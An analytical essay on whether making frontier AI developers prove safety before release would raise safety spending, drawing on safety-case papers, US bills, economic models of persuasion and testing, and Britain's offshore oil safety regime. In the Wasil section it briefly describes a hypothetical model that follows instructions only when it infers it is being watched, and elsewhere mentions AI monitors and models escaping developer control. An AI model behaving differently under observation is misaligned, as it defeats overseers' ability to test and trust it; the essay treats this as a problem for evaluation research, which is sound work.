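# Would requiring proof of safety make frontier AI developers invest more in safety?

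## Requiring developers to prove safety first

Burden reversal is a rule that forbids an activity until the developer shows that it is safe enough. Usually, a company can go ahead unless the state shows that the activity is dangerous. Nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways are long-standing exceptions, where some regulators must approve an operator's safety argument before it can build or operate. By 2024, some researchers and advocacy groups wanted the same rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop. The Future of Life Institute, one of those groups, recommended in June 2024 that developers should have to prove that a system is suitable for release.

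Part of the appeal is financial. A company that cannot sell a system until it has shown that the system is safe has a strong reason to pay for the work needed to show it, including new research. But the company needs approval, and making the system safer is only one way to get it.

### What a safety case contains

The proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and the evidence can include test results, expert opinion and outside reviews. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has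 to show otherwise. Good test results are therefore not enough on their own, because the developer still has to explain why they show that the risk is low.

The same paper sketches a case for an imaginary system of its day, a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use, while a second AI flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the system is simply not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tried. That claim rests on smaller ones, roughly these:

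- The developer has found the main ways in which a system like this could cause a catastrophe. (Evidence: a risk report that outsiders have checked.)
- For each of them there is a "red line", a level of capability below which the system could not do it. (Evidence: consultation with experts.)
- The system stays below every red line. (Evidence: the developer's own tests, and a report from outside "red-teamers", people who try to make the system misbehave.)
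- Improvements after release will not carry it over a red line. (Evidence: a forecast from past trends. The case allows for a year of better prompting and added tools, and the developer must write a new one when that allowance runs out.)

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough, even for the systems of 2024. But the third claim shows how requiring one could reward weak testing. A half-hearted tester finds fewer dangerous capabilities than a determined one, so a developer can make its case look better by testing less hard. A reviewer who sees only the results will struggle to tell whether the model lacks a capability or the tester failed to bring it out.

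Burden reversal and safety cases often appear together, but either can exist without the other. Buhl and colleagues discuss a regulator that collects safety cases only for information and has no power to punish anyone or stop a release. A law could also forbid release until a system passes a fixed list of tests, without requiring a structured argument.

### A proposal that combines the two

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe how the combination might work for AI. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a ceiling for each. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its ceiling. Their sample ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000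 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

They offer these numbers only as illustrations, but the ceilings have no unit of time, which a real rule would need. If the 1 in 100,000 ceiling applies per year, it is a hundred times looser than the one in ten million in the sketch above, though that figure is for a differently defined event. If it applies per model, the total permitted risk rises with every release. Either way, the developer would have to defend a very small probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

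Wasil and colleagues sort technical evidence into three categories: behavioural evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer trained it. They would add operational evidence about the company, such as its information security and emergency plans. Cognitive evidence is the most demanding category. In one test they describe, a developer faces two models whose outputs are identical on the chosen inputs, but one follows instructions only when it infers that somebody is watching. The developer must tell which model is which from the internals alone, then repeat the task with perhaps a hundred models, an unknown number of which are bad.

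Wasil and colleagues concede that when their paper appeared, research on the internal mechanisms of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, so no developer could have relied on such evidence. Supporters of burden reversal see this as a reason for the rule, since requiring evidence nobody can yet supply gives companies a reason to develop it. The requirement also gives companies a reason to press the regulator to accept evidence that is easier to produce. The proposal's effect on spending depends a good deal on whether companies succeed in developing the evidence or in persuading the regulator to accept less.

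### Safety cases against specific rules

The main alternative is the prescriptive rule, which names the equipment or practice required, such as a particular test or training technique. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches and argue that once a developer has done what a rule requires, it has little reason to invest in developing anything better. The regulator also has to know what to require, which is difficult when companies hold most of the expertise and the technology changes faster than the rules. Under a safety case, the developer chooses whatever methods suit the system and has to show that they are sufficient.

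Buhl and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes safety cases harder for outsiders to check than rules. A rule is usually public and short, while a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Whether a safety case passes also depends on a reviewer's judgement, so an inadequate one will sometimes get through. Rules have loopholes too, and companies can lobby over a rule's wording as well as a reviewer's verdict, so Buhl and colleagues decline to say which approach is easier to game. They think the better choice depends on the circumstances, and that several conditions favouring safety cases probably hold for frontier AI: good rules are hard to write, developers know far more than regulators, and the few companies involved can afford the expense.

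That judgement rests on reasoning rather than on a measured effect. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

They also split the developer's cost into the cost of managing risk to the standard that a safety case presupposes and the cost of keeping records and turning them into an argument. Only developers who do not already meet the standard face the first cost, so for a company already managing its risks as well as it has promised to, the requirement would mostly add paperwork. Burden reversal can therefore raise real spending only at companies that currently fall short, or by setting a standard that no company yet meets.

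### Four ways to respond

A developer facing burden reversal has four broad options, and it can mix them.

A developer required to prove safety can make safety investments, meaning spending that lowers the real risk of a system or improves knowledge of that risk. Examples include alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and hard tests whose results could stop a release. The developer can also spend on persuasion, which raises the chance of approval without lowering the risk or improving knowledge of it, such as by choosing the easier of two tests or hiring consultants to phrase a bad result well. It can escape coverage by designing or describing a system so that it falls below the size, capability or revenue threshold for the rule. Or it can relocate, and train or release the system in a country without the rule.

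Which of these benefits the developer most depends heavily on the reviewer, the regulator or independent body that decides whether to accept the safety case. The most important factor is the detection rate, the chance that the reviewer rejects the safety case for an unsafe system. When that rate is low, a well-written safety case can win approval for an unsafe system, and it costs less than making the system safe.

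Counting a company's safety staff or the pages it submits cannot separate safety investment from spending on persuasion. Suppose two developers each employ thirty people, at the same salaries, to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and each submits four hundred pages. At one company, the team keeps strengthening its tests until something fails, and the managers delay the release to fix it. At the other, the managers end the testing as soon as the results look clean. Extra pages are not always a bad sign, since writing an argument out in full can expose a hole that nobody had noticed.

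Better signs that such a requirement improves safety are harder to collect: whether the developer changed a design or postponed a release because of what it found, whether outsiders who repeat the tests get the same results, and whether people suffer less harm. Researchers can try to measure harm on oil platforms and railways, which have long accident records. A catastrophe with a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year leaves no such record, which is why much of the evidence on this question has to come from other industries.

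### Where the burden lies in current law and bills

Burden reversal differs from similar rules because it forbids the activity by default and lifts the ban only when the developer shows that the activity is safe. One way to identify it is to check whether the ban stays in place when the reviewer is late or unsure.

The American state laws on frontier AI do not meet either condition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a company-wide policy on when they will test, safeguard or halt their models) and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits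 of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers that meet these publishing, reporting and audit requirements do not need anyone's permission to release a model.

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July. Under one clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This clause does not require developers to prove safety, because the statement consists only of the company's name, addresses, main owners and some contact details.

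The bill's main requirement is that the largest developers hire a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must reply within fourteen days. Developers face penalties for skipping the assessment or misreporting their response to it, but not for a poor result. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary may then suspend the model, but must show at a hearing afterward that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

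Anthropic's own draft, which it circulated in Congress and which leaked in October 2026, requires more of the government. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Both this draft and the FRONTIER Act leave the burden of proof with the state, but the Secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect when the developer receives it, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until the government convinces a judge.

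*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. One reason is that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which has a comparable clause making the Secretary's emergency order the only federal route for restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc also reports a complaint from Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI that the draft's unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Money spent on such checks would be persuasion spending. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the passage that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill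 Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the draft omits some of what the company would like to see in law.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger proposal in September 2026. No text was public at the time, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The company would be the one that has to sue, but the government would still have to judge a model dangerous before blocking it, so these terms would not reverse the burden of proof. The "kill switch" bill in the House is similar. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack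 raises alarms* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous.

Whether mandatory testing before release puts the burden of proof on the developer depends on who can block the release, so the two requirements are easy to confuse. OpenAI has asked Congress for what Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, calls "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block any of them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, so understaffing at CAISI helps the developer. If the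 burden of proof were reversed, the developer would have to wait for the review.

It is also unclear whether the newest proposal would reverse the burden of proof. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for burden reversal in 2024, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The institute describes the act as requiring independent safety testing before AI systems "are used or deployed" and banning the most dangerous ones outright. That description does not establish whether a developer would have to prove its system safe to pass, or whether an inconclusive result would keep the system from being deployed.

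In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models. A developer could not end the pause by showing that its system is safe, because the pause ends only when the agency is ready. The reviews that follow might require developers to prove safety, depending on rules the agency has yet to write.

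The clearest example of a proposal that would actually shift the burden of proof to developers is model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Independent auditors would have to certify that a developer's safeguards are sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The group's later version, *Model Legislation* (2025), keeps permits that rest on private audits. States could not enact a similar system if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would bar any new state requirement, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model.

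## What economic models predict

Economic models reduce a company to its costs and payoffs and calculate which choice earns it the most. They are too crude to forecast how many dollars a safety rule would move into alignment research, but they do show which facts determine whether the money goes into safety or into persuasion, and how small a change in some of those facts would reverse the result.

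### What developers would spend without the rule

Companies have some reason to make AI safer even when nobody forces them to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss. The developer still gains from safety, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. But each agency bargains over the fee and keeps part of the gain, so the developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry.

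In Tsoy's model, a mandatory minimum level of safety raises total safety spending if it is higher than the level the market would have produced anyway. If the minimum is too strict, the developer may leave the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, so companies can't fake compliance and reviewers never make mistakes. The model doesn't include spending on persuading reviewers.

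Competition between developers can reduce investment in safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves one step per round. A team that skips them avoids that cost and moves faster, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

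Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones because the extra speed outweighs the occasional loss. Above 33%, both teams would do better if both were careful. But a reckless team competing with a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so recklessness remains the more successful strategy until the risk reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams need outside pressure to be careful.

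Han and colleagues test two kinds of incentives, penalties and rewards. A careful team can penalize a reckless rival by slowing it down or reward a careful one by speeding it up, but doing either slows its own development somewhat. Penalties usually work better when the risk is in the middle range, but when the risk is low, strong penalties also suppress fast development that is worthwhile in the model. Rewards do not have this drawback, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows the risk, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

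The results also hold in the model when reckless teams sometimes get caught and lose that round's earnings. If the final prize is large enough, losing some income along the way matters little compared with losing time. This favours burden reversal over fines, since a developer that cannot release its system loses time. This conclusion calls for caution because the penalties in the model come from rivals, not a regulator, and a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If a disaster also hurt the public, recklessness would stop being worthwhile for society at a risk well below 33%.

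### Convincing a reviewer

Neither of these models includes a reviewer who can make mistakes. In the standard model of persuasion, the persuader gains even though the reviewer is perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect.

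The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. Convicting is still reasonable given her evidence, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

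The prosecutor in this example cannot hide or distort the result, so all of the prosecutor's advantage comes from choosing which investigation to run. A developer that designs its own tests has the same advantage, and a law against falsifying results would not remove it.

The model also implies a limit on persuasion. The prosecutor's best conviction rate is the starting probability of guilt divided by the confidence the judge requires, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Similarly, if an AI system has an even chance of being safe and a reviewer wants to be 90% sure, the developer's best test design wins approval 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, of the time. If the reviewer wants to be only 60% sure, the figure rises to 83%. Safety work that made the system 90% likely to be safe would win approval every time under either standard, so it is worth much more to the developer when the reviewer is strict. This assumes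 that the reviewer can tell how much the safety work helped, which is hard to do for alignment research.

Tests are free in that model. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) assumes they are expensive and slow. A drug company pays for research whose results everyone can see, and confidence in the drug rises or falls as the results come in. The company applies for approval once confidence reaches the regulator's standard, and gives up if confidence falls so far that more research is not worth the money. Raising the standard makes the company give up sooner, because reaching it would take more research. A stricter standard therefore leads to more research on products that look good and less on products that look doubtful. If a product looks bad enough at the start, the company does no research, whatever standard the regulator commits to.

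Henry and Ottaviani also compare a regulator that fixes its standard in advance with one that can always ask for more evidence. Because the company pays for the research, the second regulator asks for too much, and the company gives up earlier. Both sides would be better off if the regulator committed to a somewhat lower standard at the outset. That commitment would be hard to make for frontier AI, where a reviewer would probably have to work out its standard as it went along.

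In the model, research can reveal that a product is bad but cannot improve it. AI developers can often fix the problems they find, so the model probably understates how much testing is worth to them.

Another difficulty is that a reviewer can only reward what it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores, who may work harder at teaching the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. When an important task is hard to measure and competes with a measurable one for the same person's attention, strongly rewarding the measurable task can do more harm than good, and a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

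Similarly, burden reversal could lead developers to move their best researchers from open-ended alignment work to whatever tests the reviewer scores. How serious this would be depends on whether putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the other. The two kinds of work need not compete for money, since a company can hire more people, but they may well compete for the few researchers who can do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it helps to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, which suggests paying for long-term alignment research separately from the work of getting approval.

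Test scores can also mislead in a way specific to software. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study rules that put the burden of proof on AI providers when the regulator can see only a system's outputs. They find that such a rule can keep out every bad provider and let in every good one only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing, a condition that checklists usually break.

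Suppose a service must score more than 60% on each of two tests. One model scores 40% and 100%, and another scores 100% and 40%, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores about 70% on both tests and passes without improving either model. If the regulator bans such mixtures, it may also have to refuse a single model that scores 70% on both tests, because the mixture and the single model can look the same from outside. A reviewer with access to the provider's systems could tell them apart, which is a reason to ask for more than test results.

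### A worked example

An example shows how spending on safety competes with spending on persuasion. Approval is worth 1,000 to a developer, and a rejected system earns nothing. The system has a 0.5 chance of being unsafe, and a safety programme that costs 100 cuts this to 0.1. The reviewer approves every safe system and rejects an unsafe one with a probability called the detection rate. The developer can also spend 20 on presentation, which halves the detection rate.

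The developer's expected payoff is 1,000 × (1 − chance of being unsafe × detection rate), minus what it spends. If the detection rate starts at 0.8, the four choices work out as follows:

- Neither: 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 600
- Programme: 1,000 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) − 100 = 820
- Presentation: 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) − 20 = 780
- Both: 1,000 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) − 120 = 840

The table adds the same calculations for a starting rate of 0.4, along with the chance that the system is unsafe and the reviewer approves it ("unsafe release").

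| Developer buys | Payoff at 0.8 | Unsafe release at 0.8 | Payoff at 0.4 | Unsafe release at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 10% | 800 | 30% |
| Programme | 820 | 2% | 860 | 6% |
| Presentation | 780 | 30% | **880** | 40% |
| Both | **840** | 6% | 860 | 8% |

Without a proof-of-safety requirement, the developer earns 1,000 if it spends nothing on safety and 900 if it pays for the safety programme. So it spends nothing, and the chance of an unsafe release is 50%.

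If the reviewer's detection rate is 0.8, however, the developer's best choice is to buy both the safety programme and the presentation work, and the chance of an unsafe release falls to 6%. Without the presentation work, it would be 2%. At a detection rate of 0.4, the developer buys only presentation, and the chance of an unsafe release is 40%. That is still better than having no rule, but all of the new spending goes on presentation, and the public would be safer if the developer spent nothing.

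If presentation work cannot fool the reviewer, the developer at 0.4 gets 800 by spending nothing and 860 with the programme, so it again chooses the programme. The chance of an unsafe release drops to 6%. In this example, stopping presentation work from fooling the reviewer does as much good as doubling the reviewer's detection rate.

By the same formula, the programme pays for itself at any detection rate above 0.25 if the developer can't do presentation work, but only above 0.5 if it can. Between those rates, cheap presentation replaces safety work that the rule would otherwise have made worthwhile. While presentation costs only 20, the programme on its own is never the developer's best choice, because whenever the reviewer is good enough to make the programme worthwhile, it is also worth spending 20 to fool the reviewer.

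The reviewer in this example is more naive than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. At a rate of 0.4, when the developer spends only on presentation, only 56% of approved systems are safe. A reviewer that understood this and wanted to be 90% sure that a system was safe would not approve any.

### When approval is worth a fortune

Raising the value of approval helps in one way. If approval is worth more than 1,250, rather than 1,000, the developer facing the weaker reviewer buys the programme as well as the presentation, because each extra percentage point in the chance of approval is worth more. This is probably the most encouraging part of the example for frontier AI, because a leading model can earn far more than a safety team costs.

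The models are less encouraging when a developer already has a bad product and cannot fix it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which a drug trial costs $10 million and the regulator wrongly approves 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval brings $100 million in profit, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it does not run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. At that profit, if ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and the regulator approves 80% of the effective ones, 56% of approved drugs are ineffective.

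The trial deters bluffing only while the profit is below $200 million. If an AI system is worth $10 billion and submitting it costs $10 million, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than one in a thousand unsafe systems to deter bluffing, and no test of dangerous capabilities is likely to be that reliable.

Bates and colleagues suggest limiting a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, so that a company with a bad product can never expect a net gain. For AI, that might mean allowing a small release on modest evidence and a wide one only on strong evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) analyzes the case of a company that wants approval as widely and quickly as possible.

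In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the company also chooses the size of its trial. A company whose product is worse than what is already on the market runs the smallest trial the rules allow, because the results of a small trial depend more on luck. A burden-reversal rule would therefore need to set a minimum amount of testing. In the model, a stricter standard also deters some companies with good products, particularly when revenue is low compared with the cost of a trial. That should be less of a problem for the largest AI developers than for a small company with one specialised model.

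### A standard nobody can meet

The worked example assumes that the reviewer approves every safe system. If the reviewer rejects some of them too, and presentation work is left aside, the programme has value to the developer only if the reviewer rejects safe systems less often than unsafe ones. The programme turns an unsafe system into a safe one 40% of the time. Its value is 400 times the gap between the two rejection rates, so it covers its cost of 100 only if the gap is larger than 0.25. For example, if the reviewer rejects 80% of unsafe systems, the programme costs more than it is worth once the reviewer also rejects more than 55% of safe ones.

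A reviewer that rejects everything or approves everything has a gap of zero. The developer then gains nothing from being safe, so it spends nothing on safety. It may still spend money on persuasion, though. If lobbying for an exemption costs 20 and works 3% of the time, it is still worth the money.

This is a serious problem for the claim that reversing the burden of proof would lead developers to fund new research. People disagree about whether anyone could write an acceptable safety case for a frontier system today. If nobody can, and developers expect that to remain true, the rule would stop releases without giving developers any reason to invest. It would still protect the public from unsafe systems, but it would work as a ban, and someone else would have to fund the research.

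A standard that is very difficult but possible to meet can still give developers a reason to invest in safety research. If a research project costs 100 and approval is worth 1,000, the project is worth trying as long as it has more than a 10% chance of producing the evidence that the reviewer wants. If success would come ten years later and the company discounts future income by 10% a year, the chance has to be more than about 26%. Wasil and colleagues' hope that developers would invest in understanding the inner workings of models therefore depends on both the chance of success and the wait. Similarly, companies in Henry and Ottaviani's model do no research when the prospects are poor enough.

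One way around the problem is to let developers earn something for partial progress. If a reviewer approved limited uses on limited evidence, safe systems would earn more than unsafe ones at every stage, and the reward for further research would never be too far away.

### Delay and rivals outside the rule

Safety work takes time, which puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race. At a detection rate of 0.8, the developer in the example earns 840 by buying both the safety programme and presentation, and 780 by buying presentation alone. If the programme delays the release enough to reduce the value of approval by more than 6.25%, presentation alone becomes the better choice. A delay of a few months could easily reduce it by that much if a rival takes the customers.

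A slow review does much less damage to the programme than slow safety work, because it delays every applicant. The review delay would have to remove 37.5% of the value of approval before the developer dropped the programme. A regulator worried about delay could therefore first review the systems whose developers have done the most safety work. That would be a reward in the form of speed, like those that Han and colleagues study.

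*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that outsiders will judge later, when they know how things turned out. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information.

Delay hurts a developer most when its competitor does not have to wait. In the model by Han and colleagues, a reckless team always reaches the prize before a careful one. A rule that covers only one of the two developers makes that developer the careful team and leaves the other free to be reckless. In the worked example, such a rule lowers the value of approval, and if that value falls below 625, the developer facing the better reviewer drops the programme.

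There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money per round but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Changing the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to participants' choices. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had just made one.

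The effect in the title is less certain than that one. Being ahead made players more careful in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not clearly in another (p = 0.113). Both results come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their preregistered predictions failed. People in a short game are also a poor substitute for company boards. Still, if developers copy each other's recklessness in the same way, a rival exempt from the requirement could weaken safety at covered companies even if it took few of their customers.

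The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* notes that AI development need not be an arms race if institutions favour cooperation, for instance through shared safety benchmarks and joint testing.

### Findings that rivals can copy

A good alignment technique is useful to every developer, including those that did not pay for it. Suppose two developers face the same reviewer, with a detection rate of 0.8 and no presentation work. The programme raises each developer's expected income from 600 to 920. If one developer pays the programme's cost of 100 and publishes the results, it ends up with 820 and its rival with 920. Each would prefer the other to pay, but 820 is still better than the 600 it would get without the programme, so one of them should eventually pay.

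A more ambitious research programme that costs 400 and is worth 320 to each of the two developers would be worth 640 to them together, but neither would fund it alone. Burden reversal makes the research more valuable to both but gives them no way to share the cost. They could fund it jointly, if competition law allows, or the government could subsidise it. Subsidies also raise safety investment in Tsoy's model, partly because they compensate the developer for benefits to others that it isn't paid for.

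Copying also lets rivals get approval sooner, which can reduce the value of approval to the company that did the work. The 6.25% threshold for delay applies here too. Publishing safety cases would spread good methods and let outsiders find mistakes, but it would also reduce a company's reward for discovering those methods.

### Liability after approval

Persuasion is profitable because it gets unsafe systems approved. Liability makes the developer pay for some of the harm those systems cause, so it reduces the profit from persuasion more than the profit from safety work. Suppose the developer at the 0.4 detection rate expects to pay 100 in damages for each unsafe system it releases. It now earns 880 − 0.4 × 100 = 840 with the presentation alone and 860 − 0.06 × 100 = 854 with the programme alone. It earns 852 with both and 770 with neither, so it buys only the programme.

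With a mediocre reviewer, an expected liability payment of about 59 is enough to make the programme more profitable than presentation. Without an approval rule, liability would have to exceed 250 to make the same programme worth its cost. Modest liability and a mediocre reviewer can therefore make the programme worthwhile together, even though neither would alone.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, are more wary of liability. They model companies that learn about a product by testing it before release and watching what happens afterward. In their model, a company that expects lawsuits has less reason to test a doubtful product. They conclude that liability is useful when a product brings few benefits to people other than its maker. When those benefits are large, as with a vaccine, they would shield approved products from lawsuits and have the regulator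 set lenient standards.

American law is divided on whether regulatory approval should protect companies from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues cite a 2008 Supreme Court decision that protected makers of approved medical devices from lawsuits under state law, and a 2009 decision that refused drug makers the same protection. Giving frontier AI developers this protection would remove the one cost in the example that rises when a developer persuades the reviewer to approve an unsafe system.

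The case for a shield assumes that a product's harms appear gradually, so that someone can withdraw it when evidence of harm emerges. That fits an unreliable medical chatbot better than a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm becomes known only after they begin and which are costly to undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), undoing the release may be impossible, so the reviewer has to get the decision right beforehand.

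Liability is also weakest against the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a catastrophe may leave nobody in a position to sue. The damages of 59 in the example, about 6% of the value of approval, are the average payment for each unsafe release. If only one unsafe release in a thousand leads to a catastrophe, the developer would have to expect to pay 59 times the value of approval when it happened.

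### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The example's most doubtful assumption is that spending 100 on the programme cuts the chance of an unsafe system from 0.5 to 0.1. Nobody knows how to align a system for anything like that price. If the same money cut the chance only to 0.4, the programme would lose money even with a detection rate of 0.8 and no presentation work available. Burden reversal therefore rewards safety research only to the extent that the research works or developers believe it will.

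The detection rate is nearly as uncertain. A drug regulator finds out about many of its mistakes when patients fall ill, and can then tighten its procedures. A reviewer of catastrophic AI risks would get little feedback, because an unsafe system could run for years without causing a disaster. Neither the reviewer nor the developer would know whether the rate was closer to 0.8 or 0.4, although that difference determines whether the programme gets any money.

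Bates and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both assume that the company knows how good its product is. Frontier developers often do not know this, so they deliberately bluff less often than companies in those models. Their uncertainty also gives them more incentive to test half-heartedly, because they cannot report a danger they never found.

Two simplifications make the example too pessimistic. First, the developer applies only once, whereas real developers would return to the same reviewer with every new model. At the 0.4 rate, presentation earns the developer only 20 more than the programme, so a small loss of trust in later reviews would reverse the choice. Second, the developer cares only about money. If its managers would give up 59 to avoid releasing an unsafe system, it would behave exactly as if it faced liability of 59, and choose the programme.

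## Offshore oil and gas: spending and accident records

Since the 1990s, Britain's offshore oil and gas companies have had to show that their installations are safe, and the regulator commissioned a survey of what they spent to comply. The survey separates the cost of changing an installation from the cost of preparing its safety case, so it provides real figures for quantities that are only assumed in the models.

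The rule followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988. Workers on the North Sea platform restarted a pump after maintenance, and flammable vapour escaped through a faulty flange. The explosions and fire killed 167 of the 229 people on board, according to Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The Department of Energy then regulated offshore safety through prescriptive rules. Cullen wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to take over, and every installation to have a safety case.

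The government put this into law with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Operators had to show that they had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point beyond which further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They had until the end of November 1993 to submit safety cases for existing installations, and could keep operating for two more years while HSE reviewed them. After 30 November 1995 it was an offence to run an installation without an accepted safety case.

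### How HSE evaluated its own rules

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combines two studies by its own staff with three surveys by the University of Aberdeen. The Aberdeen researchers chose 16 oil and gas operators and five drilling rig owners to cover a range of sizes, nationalities and types of installation. Between February and April 1995 they interviewed 78 people, from board members to platform managers, including safety managers at four contractors. They also asked the 21 companies for their costs, and 19 supplied usable figures. To reach ordinary workers, they handed out questionnaires at ten heliports and on flights to Shetland, and got 1,102 back.

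HSE hired outside researchers partly to encourage frank answers. It had no say in which companies took part, and the researchers removed the names before reporting. But the managers were judging a system their companies had just spent a great deal of money on, while more than half of the industry's safety cases were still awaiting HSE's acceptance. Three smaller companies were also too busy to take part. Their absence probably makes the results look a little too favourable, because managers thought the paperwork was a particular problem for small firms.

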